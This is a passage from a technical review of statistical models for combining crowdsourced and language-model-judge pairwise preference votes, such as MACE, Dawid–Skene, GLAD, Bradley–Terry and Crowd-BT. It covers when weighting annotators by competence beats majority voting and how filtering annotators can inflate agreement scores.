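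The same approach works for label frequencies. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding* (Carpenter, 2011) models judgements of whether documents are relevant to a search topic, and lets the share of relevant documents vary by topic around a common average. For comparisons of language-model outputs, an annotator model could let the share of ties vary in the same way between prompts or pairs of systems.

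### Difficult comparisons

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), introduced GLAD, a model for two-way choices that estimates the difficulty of each item as well as the ability of each annotator. The chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−ab))

Here a is the annotator's ability and b, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 60% of the time when b is 0.2, 88% when b is 1, and 99.8% when b is 3. As b approaches zero, everyone's accuracy approaches 50%, as it should for two equally good outputs. An annotator with negative ability is usually wrong.

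Each vote has weight ab in log odds, so an item's difficulty scales all its votes by the same factor. If the abilities are known and both answers are equally likely beforehand, difficulty affects how certain the label is but not which answer is chosen. Modelling difficulty can still change labels indirectly, by improving the estimates of ability.

In a simulation by Whitehill and colleagues, 50 labellers judged 1,000 images, half of them easy. Everyone was right on the easy images, but on the hard ones good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Majority vote mislabelled 11.2% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%.

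Across all the images, the bad labellers were right 77% of the time, so a model that ignores image difficulty would give their votes about a third of the weight of a good labeller's. On the hard images, their votes should get about one eighteenth of the weight. The paper's ratio of 25 good labellers to one bad labeller is probably reversed, because a majority vote would almost never be wrong with that many good labellers.

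Modelling item difficulty adds at least one parameter per comparison. CrowdRAG-25 has five votes per comparison, and a 3–2 split may mean either that the pair is close or that some annotators were careless. Paun and colleagues found the Phrase Detectives data too sparse to fit models with item difficulty, even though the median item had seven votes.

Paun and colleagues also tested models based on a 2008 manuscript by Bob Carpenter, which subtract an item's difficulty from an annotator's ability. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, their scores for predicting hidden votes were:

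| What the hierarchical model includes | Score |
|---|---|
| Differences between annotators | −4.71 |
| Differences between annotators and items | −4.79 |
| Differences between items only | −5.97 |

Modelling item difficulty did not help once the model also accounted for annotators. It may be more useful for comparisons of language-model outputs, because many outputs are close in quality.

Researchers can check whether they need to model item difficulty. Han and colleagues simulate new votes from a fitted model and compare them with the real ones. If each comparison has five votes and the real data contain fewer 4–1 splits than the simulations, that would suggest the comparisons differ in difficulty. Their full model has three parameters per item: its difficulty, how sharply it separates good annotators from bad ones, and how easy the answer is to guess. Five votes per item are too few to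 estimate all three reliably.

### Scores instead of labels

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each output a score s. The chance that output i beats output j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ)/(e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)) = 1/(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers usually set the average score to zero.

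Other annotator models can score individual outputs or give each system one score for all prompts. System scores are enough for a leaderboard, but they don't show which prompts the weaker system did better on.

The advantage of scores is that votes on one pair provide information about others. For the 15 pairs in a CrowdRAG-25 topic, MACE infers 15 separate labels, each from that pair's five votes and the model's estimates about those annotators. Bradley–Terry uses all 75 votes to estimate six scores, one per response, of which only five are free.

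Suppose A beats B by four votes to one, and B beats C by the same margin. The model then predicts a 94% chance that A beats C, even if nobody has compared them. If five people do compare them and three prefer C, the fitted chance that A beats C is still 63%, because the votes on the other pairs outweigh the narrow majority.

This only works if outputs appear in more than one pair. If a prompt has just two outputs, the difference between their scores depends entirely on the votes for that one comparison. An output that wins every vote also has no finite best score, because raising its score always improves the fit. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) solve this in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* by adding an imaginary opponent against which every item has one win and one loss.

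The basic model doesn't allow for ties either. A simple solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side. *EmoPrefer* (2025), a study of whether language models understand people's emotion preferences, instead adds a parameter c, so that the chance of a tie is c/(wᵢ + wⱼ + c), where wᵢ = e^sᵢ.

This formula makes ties depend on the outputs' combined strength rather than on how close their strengths are. With c = 1, two outputs of strength 10 would tie only 5% of the time, while outputs of strengths 10 and 0.1 would tie 9% of the time. Replacing c with c√(wᵢwⱼ) corrects this, so the first pair would tie 33% of the time and the second 9%.

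### Ranking with unreliable judges

Plain Bradley–Terry counts everyone's votes equally. Chen and colleagues' Crowd-BT gives each annotator a reliability η, the probability of reporting the true preference. If p is the Bradley–Terry chance that i beats j, then:

P(annotator prefers i) = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

An η of 1 means perfect reliability, 0.5 means random clicking, and 0 means the annotator always reverses the answer. If η is at least 0.5, the annotator in effect follows the scores with probability 2η − 1 and otherwise flips a coin, so 2η − 1 corresponds to competence in MACE. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses the same kind of coin flip to model how language models make difficult choices.

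Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on people. They showed 624 crowd workers pairs of passages from 491 documents and asked which was harder to read, collecting 12,728 comparisons. The table shows how often each method ordered two documents correctly, according to their known grade levels:

| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair, then Bradley–Terry | 66.9% |
| Bradley–Terry on all votes | 68.2% |
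| Bradley–Terry with a noise level per annotator | 68.6% |
| Crowd-BT | 69.8% |

The improvement over plain Bradley–Terry is small, probably because the annotators were generally good. In simulations where annotators were right only 67% of the time on average, accuracy rose from 80% to 87%. Taking a majority vote first did worst, which is unsurprising because it discards the difference between a 5–0 and a 3–2 split.

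Two models from early 2026 use a different definition of reliability. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, multiply the difference between two scores by a judge's sensitivity γ:

P(judge prefers i) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the difference by a parameter σ, which is equivalent to multiplying it by γ = 1/σ. Its model, BT-σ, can also use the probabilities that language models assign to each answer, rather than just the answers they choose.

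An inattentive judge and an insensitive judge behave alike on close pairs but not on obvious ones. The table shows how often each would choose the better output:

| Score gap | Standard judge | Inattentive (η = 0.8) | Insensitive (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 88% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 80% | 98% |

Xu and colleagues argue that the sensitivity version suits language models, which rarely give deliberately wrong answers but differ in how well they detect small differences in quality. Crowd workers who click through without reading are more like the inattentive judge. A few very easy comparisons can show which description fits a given pool better.

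Both 2026 models were tested only with language models as judges. Qian and colleagues used eight small open-weight models to compare summaries and chatbot replies, then correlated the resulting rankings with human scores. Using the judges' probabilities, BT-σ raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.50 for summaries and from 0.58 to 0.60 for replies. Using plain choices, which are closer to what human annotators provide, it raised the average from 0.47 to 0.48 for summaries and from 0.57 to 0.60 for replies.

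Judges with a low σ, meaning those estimated to be more reliable, tended to agree better with people. The correlation between 1/σ and agreement was 0.72 for summaries and 0.67 for replies. These judges also seldom contradicted themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena using ten language-model judges. The rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes was 0.970 when all judges counted equally and 0.996 when judges were weighted by their estimated sensitivities. The weighting also moved GPT-4 from third to first place, which matched general opinion at the time. But its lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003, and both scores had a margin of error of about 0.21.

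The paper also reports 5% narrower confidence intervals for the weighted scores, but this isn't evidence of greater precision, because the scores covered a range about a third smaller. A simulation provides better evidence for the model. When judges differed in sensitivity, the unweighted model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less often as the data grew, because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates.

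There is less evidence from human annotators. Chen and colleagues tested an earlier relative of BT-σ that gives each annotator a noise level, and it did slightly worse than Crowd-BT. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also estimates each rater's reliability, and reports more consistent rankings than standard Bradley–Terry on human evaluations of generative models.

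### Preferences that don't fit one scale

All these ranking models assume that outputs have a single order of quality and that judges differ only in how well they perceive it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that human preferences can form cycles when different criteria decide different comparisons. For instance, someone may prefer A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it is more complete, and C to A because it is more accurate.

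A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if every member is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three outputs A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either output being preferred in every pair. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* addresses this by combining several rankings, and this predicted language models' choices better than a single ranking did.

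Another option is to estimate a separate preference for each comparison. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) does this for language-model judges, and also estimates each judge's sensitivity and lean towards one side. The estimated preferences can then form cycles, but votes on one pair no longer provide direct information about other pairs.

One method uses an annotator model to predict which majority votes are wrong. On Chatbot Arena data, the majority of 17 judges was wrong 34% of the time. Among the half of majority votes that the method predicted were least likely to be wrong, the error rate was 19.5%. It was 22.2% when the half was chosen using the uncertainty of Dawid–Skene labels instead.

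The table compares the main models. All except BT-σ and the judge-aware model have been used on human votes:

| Model | What it estimates | Main assumptions | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | labels; competence and guessing habits | one true label; equal difficulty | several votes per comparison; repeat annotators |
| Dawid–Skene | labels and their frequencies; confusion matrices | one true label; equal difficulty | many votes per annotator for each true label |
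| Hierarchical Dawid–Skene | the same, plus the average annotator and the spread | annotators vary around one average | enough annotators to estimate the spread; few votes each |
| GLAD | labels; ability; difficulty | one true label; two answers | many votes per comparison |
| Bradley–Terry | scores | one scale; equally reliable judges | outputs or systems linked by shared comparisons |
| Crowd-BT | scores; chance of reporting the true preference | one scale; errors even on obvious pairs | linked comparisons; repeat annotators |
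| BT-σ and the judge-aware model | scores; sensitivity | one scale; few errors on obvious pairs | linked comparisons; at least two judges, each with many comparisons |

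## When does competence weighting beat majority voting?

Weighting votes by competence improves labels when some annotators are much better than others and the model can identify the better ones. Researchers need an answer key to measure the improvement. Subjective comparisons don't have one, so the clearest evidence comes from simulations and from tasks with correct answers, such as naming the animal in a photograph.

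Suppose five annotators choose between two equally common answers and make their mistakes independently. Two of them are right 95% of the time and the other three 55% of the time. Ideal weighting gives each vote the weight that MACE would use if it knew everyone's true competence:

| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 87.5% |
| One of the good annotators alone | 95.0% |
| Ideal weighting | 95.7% |

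Majority voting fails mainly when both good annotators are right and the other three are all wrong, which occurs on 8.2% of comparisons. With ideal weights, the other three decide the result only when the two good annotators disagree. The whole pool, ideally weighted, scores just 0.7 points higher than one good annotator alone, so nearly all of the benefit comes from identifying the good annotators.

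This benefit shrinks quickly as annotators become more alike:

| Accuracy of two annotators | Accuracy of the other three | Majority vote | Ideal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | 87.5% | 95.7% |
| 85% | 70% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| 80% | 70% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| 75% | 70% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 71% | 71% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

In the last two rows, ideal weighting and the majority vote produce identical labels. The better two annotators need an accuracy above 78% for their combined weight to outvote three people who are right 70% of the time.

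How common each answer is also matters. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli et al., 2025) proves that when annotators are equally skilled and equally accurate on both answers, no method can beat the majority vote unless the more common answer's share exceeds the annotators' accuracy. In one of the paper's simulations, three annotators were each right 70% of the time and one answer was correct for 80% of items. The majority vote was right 78.6% of the time. An ideal method, which accepts the rarer answer only if all three annotators vote for it, was right 84.1% of the time.

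If researchers randomly choose which output to label A and which to label B, both answers are equally common, and the advantage that comes from one answer being more common disappears. If they instead record each vote by the model it favours, and one model usually wins, they can gain some accuracy, but only by deciding close votes in that model's favour.

### Results on tasks with known answers

Hovy and colleagues also compared MACE's labels with the experts' on their three crowdsourced datasets, which have ten votes per item:

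| Task | Items | Majority vote | MACE | MACE without the least certain 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 800 | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Which event came first? | 462 | 93% | 94% | 97% |
| Which sense does a word have? | 177 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

MACE corrected about 24 labels on the first task and five on the second. The last column, for the variational version, isn't directly comparable with the others because it omits the hardest items. A fairer comparison is with majority voting that leaves an item blank unless, say, seven of the ten annotators agree. Hovy and colleagues found that this also raised accuracy, but by less, and left more items without a label.

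A likely reason for the small gains is that ten votes from mostly good annotators leave few mistakes to correct. Poor estimates of competence don't explain them, since the variational version's estimates correlated closely with annotators' true accuracy.

Paun and colleagues tested six models on the same three datasets and on 5,892 phrases in four categories from the online game Phrase Detectives. The table also includes the models' scores for predicting hidden votes (closer to zero is better). The Phrase Detectives scores leave out players with fewer than five votes.

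| Method | Sentence task: correct labels | Sentence task: hidden votes | Phrase Detectives: correct labels | Phrase Detectives: hidden votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% | – | 88% | – |
| One confusion matrix for everyone | 89% | −5.93 | 87% | −4.67 |
| Item difficulty only | 89% | −5.97 | – | – |
| MACE | 93% | −4.86 | 93% | −3.52 |
| Dawid–Skene | 92% | −4.98 | 94% | −2.99 |
| Hierarchical Dawid–Skene | 93% | −4.71 | 89% | −3.02 |
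| Annotator ability and item difficulty | 93% | −4.79 | – | – |

The two models that don't account for differences between annotators did no better than the majority vote. On the other two tasks, every method had the same accuracy, 94% for the order of events and 99% for word senses.

Models that predicted votes better did not always infer labels more accurately. For the order of events, models that account for individual annotators scored about −2.6 on hidden votes and the others scored −5.84, yet their labels were equally accurate. For word senses, Dawid–Skene predicted hidden votes worst, though its labels were still 99% correct. It overfitted because nearly all the annotators were more than 95% accurate, which left little to learn about them individually.

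Majority voting scored 88% overall on Phrase Detectives, but averaged over the four categories, it found only 63% of the phrases that belonged to each, compared with 84% for MACE and 87% for Dawid–Skene. Players who always chose the most common category could outvote those who recognized a rare one. Majority voting could miss true ties in the same way if they are rare and careless annotators seldom press the tie button.

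A recent comparison shows more clearly when weighting helps. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, ran the main methods on six datasets with answer keys. They report F1, a score that combines how many items of each category a method finds with how often its labels are right. The spread is the standard deviation of annotators' accuracy, in percentage points:

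| Task | Votes per item | Spread of accuracy | Majority vote | MACE | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre of a piece of music | 4.2 | 24 | 0.694 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| Is a film review positive? | 5.5 | 17 | 0.889 | 0.916 | 0.915 |
| Animals that look alike | 5.0 | 15 | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 10 | 12 | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.929 |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR10N) | 3 | 6 | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.908 |
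| Everyday photographs (CIFAR10H) | 51 | 6 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

MACE's gain over majority voting was largest where annotators differed most in accuracy, and zero where they were similarly accurate. The number of votes doesn't explain this pattern. CIFAR10N has only three votes per photograph and about 9% of its majority labels are wrong, but no method improved on those labels by more than half a point.

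There are only six datasets, and they also differ in other ways. Part of the spread in annotators' measured accuracy is noise, because accuracy measured from a handful of answers is imprecise. The gain on the sentence task was too small to distinguish from zero, although Hovy and colleagues had found a gain of three points on mostly the same items. Some of the difference between the two studies may come from how they broke ties, since ten votes can split five to five.

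Dawid–Skene beat MACE by two points on the animal photographs. Some species are easy to mistake for each other, and a confusion matrix can represent those mistakes. The 20 annotators each labelled about 2,600 photographs, enough to estimate a matrix with 15 rows. Wullschleger and colleagues got slightly better results on four of the six datasets with models that also estimate item difficulty.

A fault probably explains why the real-data results of Purificato and colleagues seem to contradict these findings. In their study, Dawid–Skene, GLAD and MACE each scored about 50% on the film reviews, the score expected from random guessing. Wullschleger and colleagues found that all three beat the majority vote on the same reviews.

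### A single competence can be too simple

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, compared 17 methods on five datasets and found none that was best everywhere. They didn't include MACE, but they did include ZenCrowd, which resembles it in giving each annotator a single reliability. These are the accuracies on the four tasks with fixed answers:

| Task | Possible answers | Majority vote | ZenCrowd | Dawid–Skene |
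|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two products the same? | 2 | 89.7% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 2 | 93.3% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| How relevant is a document? | 4 | 54.2% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| How adult is a website? | 4 | 36.0% | 35.3% | 36.1% |

On document relevance, ZenCrowd, which gives each annotator a single competence score, did six points worse than majority voting, and its accuracy fell once each document had four or more votes. The average worker was right only 53% of the time, and Zheng, Li and colleagues suspect that ZenCrowd is too sensitive to poor answers. Dawid–Skene, which estimates each annotator's error rates separately for each true answer, did seven points better than majority voting with the same votes. A single competence score can therefore make results worse than majority voting if annotators' mistakes depend on the true answer.

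The product task illustrates such mistakes. Workers needed to find only one difference to know that two products weren't the same, but they had to check every feature to be sure of a match, so they missed many matches. These misses barely lower accuracy, because "different" is the right answer 88% of the time. The F1 score for finding matches was 59% for the majority vote, 64% for ZenCrowd and 72% for Dawid–Skene. Comparisons of model outputs may have a similar asymmetry, since one visible flaw is enough to prefer the other output, but judging a tie requires checking both carefully.

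### When good annotators are scarce

Real datasets seldom contain a majority of guessers, so Hovy and colleagues simulated such datasets. They created 20 annotators, up to ten of whom were good (right 95% of the time), and had ten of the 20 judge each of 100 items. The bad annotators either guessed at random or always chose the first label. To reach high accuracy, MACE needed fewer good annotators than majority voting. When the bad annotators guessed at random, MACE's advantage also appeared with fewer good annotators if there were four possible labels instead of two.

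If two of the ten annotators on an item are good and the other eight flip coins, the majority vote is right about 72% of the time (with ties broken at random) and ideal weighting 95%. If the other eight always choose the first label, the majority vote always picks that label and is right only half the time.

In these simulations, the variational version of MACE did worse than plain EM once most annotators were bad. Hovy and colleagues attribute this to its priors and recommend changing them when most annotators are bad. The prior for guessing is a likely cause when people always choose the first label, because it gives them too much credit when that label is right.

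Hovy and colleagues conclude that researchers could drop minimum ratings for workers and recruit faster. Their simulations support this on accuracy, but researchers would still pay for the worthless guesses, which make up eight of every ten votes in the calculation above.

A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) used five experts, five mediocre annotators and two who were usually wrong. With three, five or seven votes per item, Dawid–Skene was six to seven points more accurate than the majority vote. Without the two bad annotators, the gain was 3.0 to 3.5 points.

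A simpler reliability weight hardly helped, and with three votes it was exactly as accurate as the majority. The scale of the weights matters here. If each vote is weighted by the annotator's accuracy, someone who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 0.95 and always loses to two opponents who are right 55% of the time, because their combined weight is 1.10. With the log-odds weights that MACE uses, the better annotator's weight of 2.94 outweighs the opponents' combined 0.40.

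### How many comparisons per annotator?

The simulated annotators each judged between 375 and 875 items on average, far more than most crowd workers do. With less data, a model can still detect large differences in annotators' skill but not small ones.

If two annotators were each tested on 16 comparisons with known answers, about as many pairs as a typical CrowdRAG-25 worker judged, one who is right 55% of the time would match or beat one who is right 95% of the time in only 0.3% of tests. An annotator who is right 70% of the time would match or beat one who is right 80% of the time in about a third of tests, but in only 6% if each test had 100 comparisons. Without known answers, estimates of accuracy are even less reliable, because the model has to compare each annotator's votes with other people's imperfect votes.

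Small differences in annotators' accuracy are hard to detect, but weighting for them also gains little. When two annotators are right 80% of the time and the other three 70%, ideal weighting is only 0.4 points more accurate than majority voting. Wrong weights can lower accuracy by much more than that. If the model mistakenly gives two of the 70% annotators enough weight to outvote the other three, accuracy falls from 88.7% under majority voting to 85.3%.

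A hierarchical model reduces this risk. MACE's default prior, however, favors competences near 0 and 1, so it probably increases the risk when annotators have similar skills and have cast few votes.

Many votes per item can partly make up for few items per person. On the sentence task, most of the 164 annotators judged only 20 items each, yet MACE gained three points in the original test. Each item had ten votes, so the model could compare every answer with nine others. At least one person also judged all 800 items, which helped link the other annotators' judgements.

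If the number of votes is fixed, getting more comparisons per person means hiring fewer people. CrowdRAG-25 has 6,760 votes per criterion from 420 workers. About 68 workers could have supplied them by judging 100 pairs each, which would take nearly three hours per person at the same pace. Estimates of competence would improve considerably, but the labels would reflect the tastes of far fewer people.

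Known answers also provide evidence about annotators. In a simulation on the document-relevance task, Zheng, Li and colleagues used each worker's results on 20 known items as a starting estimate, and ZenCrowd's accuracy rose from 48% to 55%. For the other methods and tasks with fixed answers, accuracy rose or fell by less than 1.5 points. The change was close to zero for the tweets, which already had 20 votes each.

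### Mistakes that annotators share

The calculations so far assume that annotators make mistakes independently. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that majority voting also relies on this assumption. MACE and Dawid–Skene drop the assumption that annotators are equally skilled but still treat their errors as independent given the true label.

Suppose five annotators are each right 85% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. Now suppose that 10% of comparisons contain a trap that everyone falls for, such as a confident false statement, and that the remaining mistakes are independent. Each annotator is still right 85% of the time overall, but the majority vote is right only 90% of the time. Adding votes or weighting them can't raise this figure, because nobody votes for the right answer on the trap comparisons.

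If only some annotators fall for the trap, weighting helps when the model gives more weight to those who avoid it. But weighting can also do harm, because annotators who share a mistake agree with each other and can therefore look competent, as in the earlier example of two annotators who always chose the longer output.

Workers on the website task probably shared mistakes. The average worker gave the right answer 65% of the time, but none of the ten methods that Zheng, Li and colleagues tried got more than 37% of the labels right. Independent mistakes would tend to cancel out and make the combined labels more accurate than the average worker. The busiest workers may have been less accurate than average, but many workers may also have applied a different standard from the answer key. Collecting more than five votes per website didn't help.

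Language-model judges have similar problems. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025) combined the verdicts of up to ten models on whether replies contained invented facts and whether answers to trick questions were true. Dawid–Skene beat majority voting by at most 0.6 points, and by only 0.05 points when five larger models checked for invented facts. Sun and colleagues observed that their judges sometimes made the same errors. The judges may also have been too similar in skill for weighting to matter much.

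Their own method also trains a small language model on the text being judged, which provides evidence beyond the votes. With the smaller judges, it raised accuracy on invented facts from 76% to 81%. For human votes, known answers to some trap comparisons could serve the same purpose by showing which annotators avoid the trap.

### Spending a fixed number of votes

Zheng, Li and colleagues found that accuracy on the tweets rose by around 20 points as the number of votes per item went from one to ten, but only slightly from ten to 20. They recommend majority voting for anyone who has more than 20 votes per item and wants a simple method, and Dawid–Skene otherwise.

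Researchers who use majority voting waste money by collecting an even number of votes. Adding a sixth vote to a 3–2 split produces either 4–2, which leaves the label unchanged, or a 3–3 tie. If there are two possible answers, annotators are equally skilled and ties are broken by a coin flip, a majority vote among four annotators is exactly as accurate as one among three. In tests by Hovy and colleagues, the accuracy of majority voting levelled off or fell when the number of votes went from odd to even.

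Weighted votes rarely draw, so an even number of annotators is less of a problem for MACE than for majority voting. If one annotator is right 95% of the time and another 55%, following the better one gives the right answer 95% of the time, while flipping a coin whenever they disagree gives it 75% of the time. An odd number of annotators can still draw if "tie" is one of the options, because five votes can split two, two and one.

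Without a tie option, researchers can get the same labels as a five-vote majority with fewer votes. They ask three people, stop if all three agree, and otherwise add one person at a time until an answer has three votes, since the remaining votes couldn't change the result. This takes an average of 3.5 votes per comparison if each annotator is right 85% of the time, and 3.8 if each is right 72% of the time. However, disputed comparisons get more votes and so count for more in Krippendorff's alpha, which makes agreement look lower than it is. Calculating alpha from only the first three votes on each comparison avoids this.

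**More votes or more comparisons?** The answer depends on the purpose of the labels. If the aim is to find out which of two systems is better overall, new comparisons are usually worth more than extra votes. When labels are right with probability a, a system's measured lead shrinks to 2a − 1 times its true lead. For two closely matched systems, the number of comparisons needed to detect the lead is then proportional to 1/(2a − 1)². With k votes per comparison, the total number of votes is proportional to k/(2a − 1)². Relative to one vote per comparison, the totals are:

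| Accuracy of a single vote | One vote per comparison | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 85% | 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

Spreading single votes over new comparisons is therefore cheaper, and the saving grows with the annotators' accuracy. This assumes that new prompts and outputs cost almost nothing and that mistakes don't favor either system. But single votes provide no information about agreement or competence. A compromise is to have every annotator judge the same set of perhaps 100 comparisons, then use the remaining votes on new ones.

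Extra votes are more useful when individual labels have to be right, for instance in a set of examples for testing other methods. For training data, their value depends on how much wrong labels hurt the trained model. Wullschleger and colleagues trained classifiers on majority-vote labels and on the true labels. For film reviews, the true labels raised F1 only from 0.688 to 0.697, so better aggregation could improve it very little. For music, they raised F1 from 0.635 to 0.783, and training on Dawid–Skene labels gave 0.677, a little over a quarter of the possible improvement.

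## Does competence modelling help when there is no answer key?

In CrowdRAG-25, removing roughly the lowest-scoring quarter of annotators more than doubled average alpha, from 0.19 to 0.41. This looks like evidence that MACE improved the labels, but Gienapp and colleagues used the model in two separate ways:

- They weighted all the votes by competence to infer a label for each comparison.
- They then discarded the judgements of the annotators with the lowest competence, keeping at least three judgements per pair, and calculated alpha again.

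The alpha of 0.41 doesn't measure how accurate the inferred labels are, because it comes from the discarding and the labels come from the weighting.

Alpha rose further, to 0.48, when the researchers also left out the 290 pairs on which the five votes mostly produced no majority:

| Criterion | All annotators and pairs | Lowest quarter removed | Unclear pairs removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical correctness | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
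| Logical coherence | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Stylistic coherence | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Broad coverage | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Deep coverage | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Internal consistency | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Overall quality | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| **Average** | **0.19** | **0.41** | **0.48** |

### How filtering raises agreement by itself

Since competence estimates depend mainly on agreement, removing the annotators with the lowest estimates removes disagreement, even if they are as skilled as everyone else. Here is a small example in which four annotators each get three of four comparisons right:

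| Comparison | True answer | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | B | B | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | B | A |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | B | B |

Six of the 24 pairs of votes differ, so the observed disagreement is 0.25. There are six As and ten Bs, which makes the expected disagreement 0.5 and alpha 0.5. Annotator 4 agrees with the others only half the time, because the other three happened to make their mistake on the same comparison. Removing annotator 4 raises alpha to 1 but leaves every majority label unchanged, including the wrong one on comparison 1, where only annotator 4 was right.

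A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be in CrowdRAG-25. Suppose all workers were equally skilled and made independent mistakes, there were two possible answers, and alpha was 0.19. A worker's measured agreement with four other people on each of 16 pairs would still vary by luck, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The lowest quarter of workers would appear to agree with the others no more often than chance, and removing them would raise alpha to about 0.3.

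Luck matters less if MACE scores workers on all seven criteria together. If a worker's 112 judgements were all independent, luck alone would let the same filter raise alpha only to about 0.24. The seven answers about a pair overlap, so the actual figure would be somewhat higher. Luck could explain from about a fifth to half of the observed rise, or slightly more. The rest suggests that workers did differ in care, skill or taste.

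Discarding workers with low MACE competence brings back the problem that Hovy and colleagues criticized in filtering by average agreement. The result also depends on an arbitrary cutoff, since removing a third of the workers would probably have raised alpha more than removing a quarter did.

Selecting pairs by whether they had a majority has the same flaw. If five people choose at random among three answers, 37% of comparisons have no majority. Dropping them raises nominal alpha from 0 to 0.12, even though every vote is random. In CrowdRAG-25 the effect on any one criterion would be weaker, because a pair stayed in if it had a majority on at least four of the seven criteria.

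Gienapp and colleagues have several reasons to consider their labels reliable. Filtering doesn't guarantee a high alpha, since agreement on separate ratings was only 0.21 after the same filter, although they report no unfiltered figure for that small pilot. They also note that agreement after both corrections matches or exceeds that of earlier studies on search and summarization, but this comparison is fair only if those studies filtered annotators and items just as heavily.

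For their expert check, the researchers judged 30 pairs themselves, all from the 290 unclear ones, so we can't use it to tell whether the labels on the other 1,062 pairs are correct.

The strongest evidence that the labels contain real information is the gap between the grades for GPT-4o's responses and the human ones. When the researchers ranked the six responses to each topic, GPT-4o's received an average grade of 4.1 out of 6 and the human ones 3.0. Random labels would have given both about 3.5. This doesn't show that weighting helped, though, because an ordinary majority vote might have produced the same gap.

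### Weighting or removing annotators

Weighting can do almost everything that removal can, since an annotator with a competence near zero has almost no influence. Removal followed by a majority vote is cruder, because it ignores an annotator just below the cutoff but counts one just above it as much as the best annotator.

Fleisig and colleagues tested removing annotators from two datasets in which other quality checks had already identified the spammers. There were 19 spammers among the 123 annotators in DICES-350, a dataset about harmful language, and 40 among the 207 in a survey of crowd workers' opinions. The researchers ranked annotators separately by MACE competence, average Cohen's kappa and CrowdTruth score, then removed more and more people from the bottom of each ranking.

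Because 85% of the DICES-350 annotators are genuine, removing nobody classifies 85% of them correctly. A filter is more accurate than this only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa were more accurate than removing nobody when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and were most accurate when they removed 2–4%. In the survey, no method was more accurate than removing nobody.

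Most spammers' answers were hard to tell apart from those of genuine annotators. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than click at random, so they looked more consistent than genuine annotators. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of people, the average answers drifted away from those of the genuine annotators.

The CrowdRAG-25 filter removed about five times that share. The comparison isn't exact, because both of these datasets collect opinions, while CrowdRAG-25 collects judgements about qualities of a text. But the survey had only 16 questions, and the typical CrowdRAG-25 worker judged only 16 pairs, so there is similarly little evidence about each person. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends finding out why annotators disagree before filtering by agreement, and improving the guidelines instead of filtering where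 possible.

Removing the weaker judges can work well when the judges are language models. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined the verdicts of 38 to 174 models on each of four benchmarks with known correct answers, and used half of the answers to estimate each judge's accuracy. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs, a weighted vote of all 38 judges was right 73.9% of the time, and a weighted vote of the best three was right 80.3%. On RewardBench, the figures were 93.6% and 95.7%.

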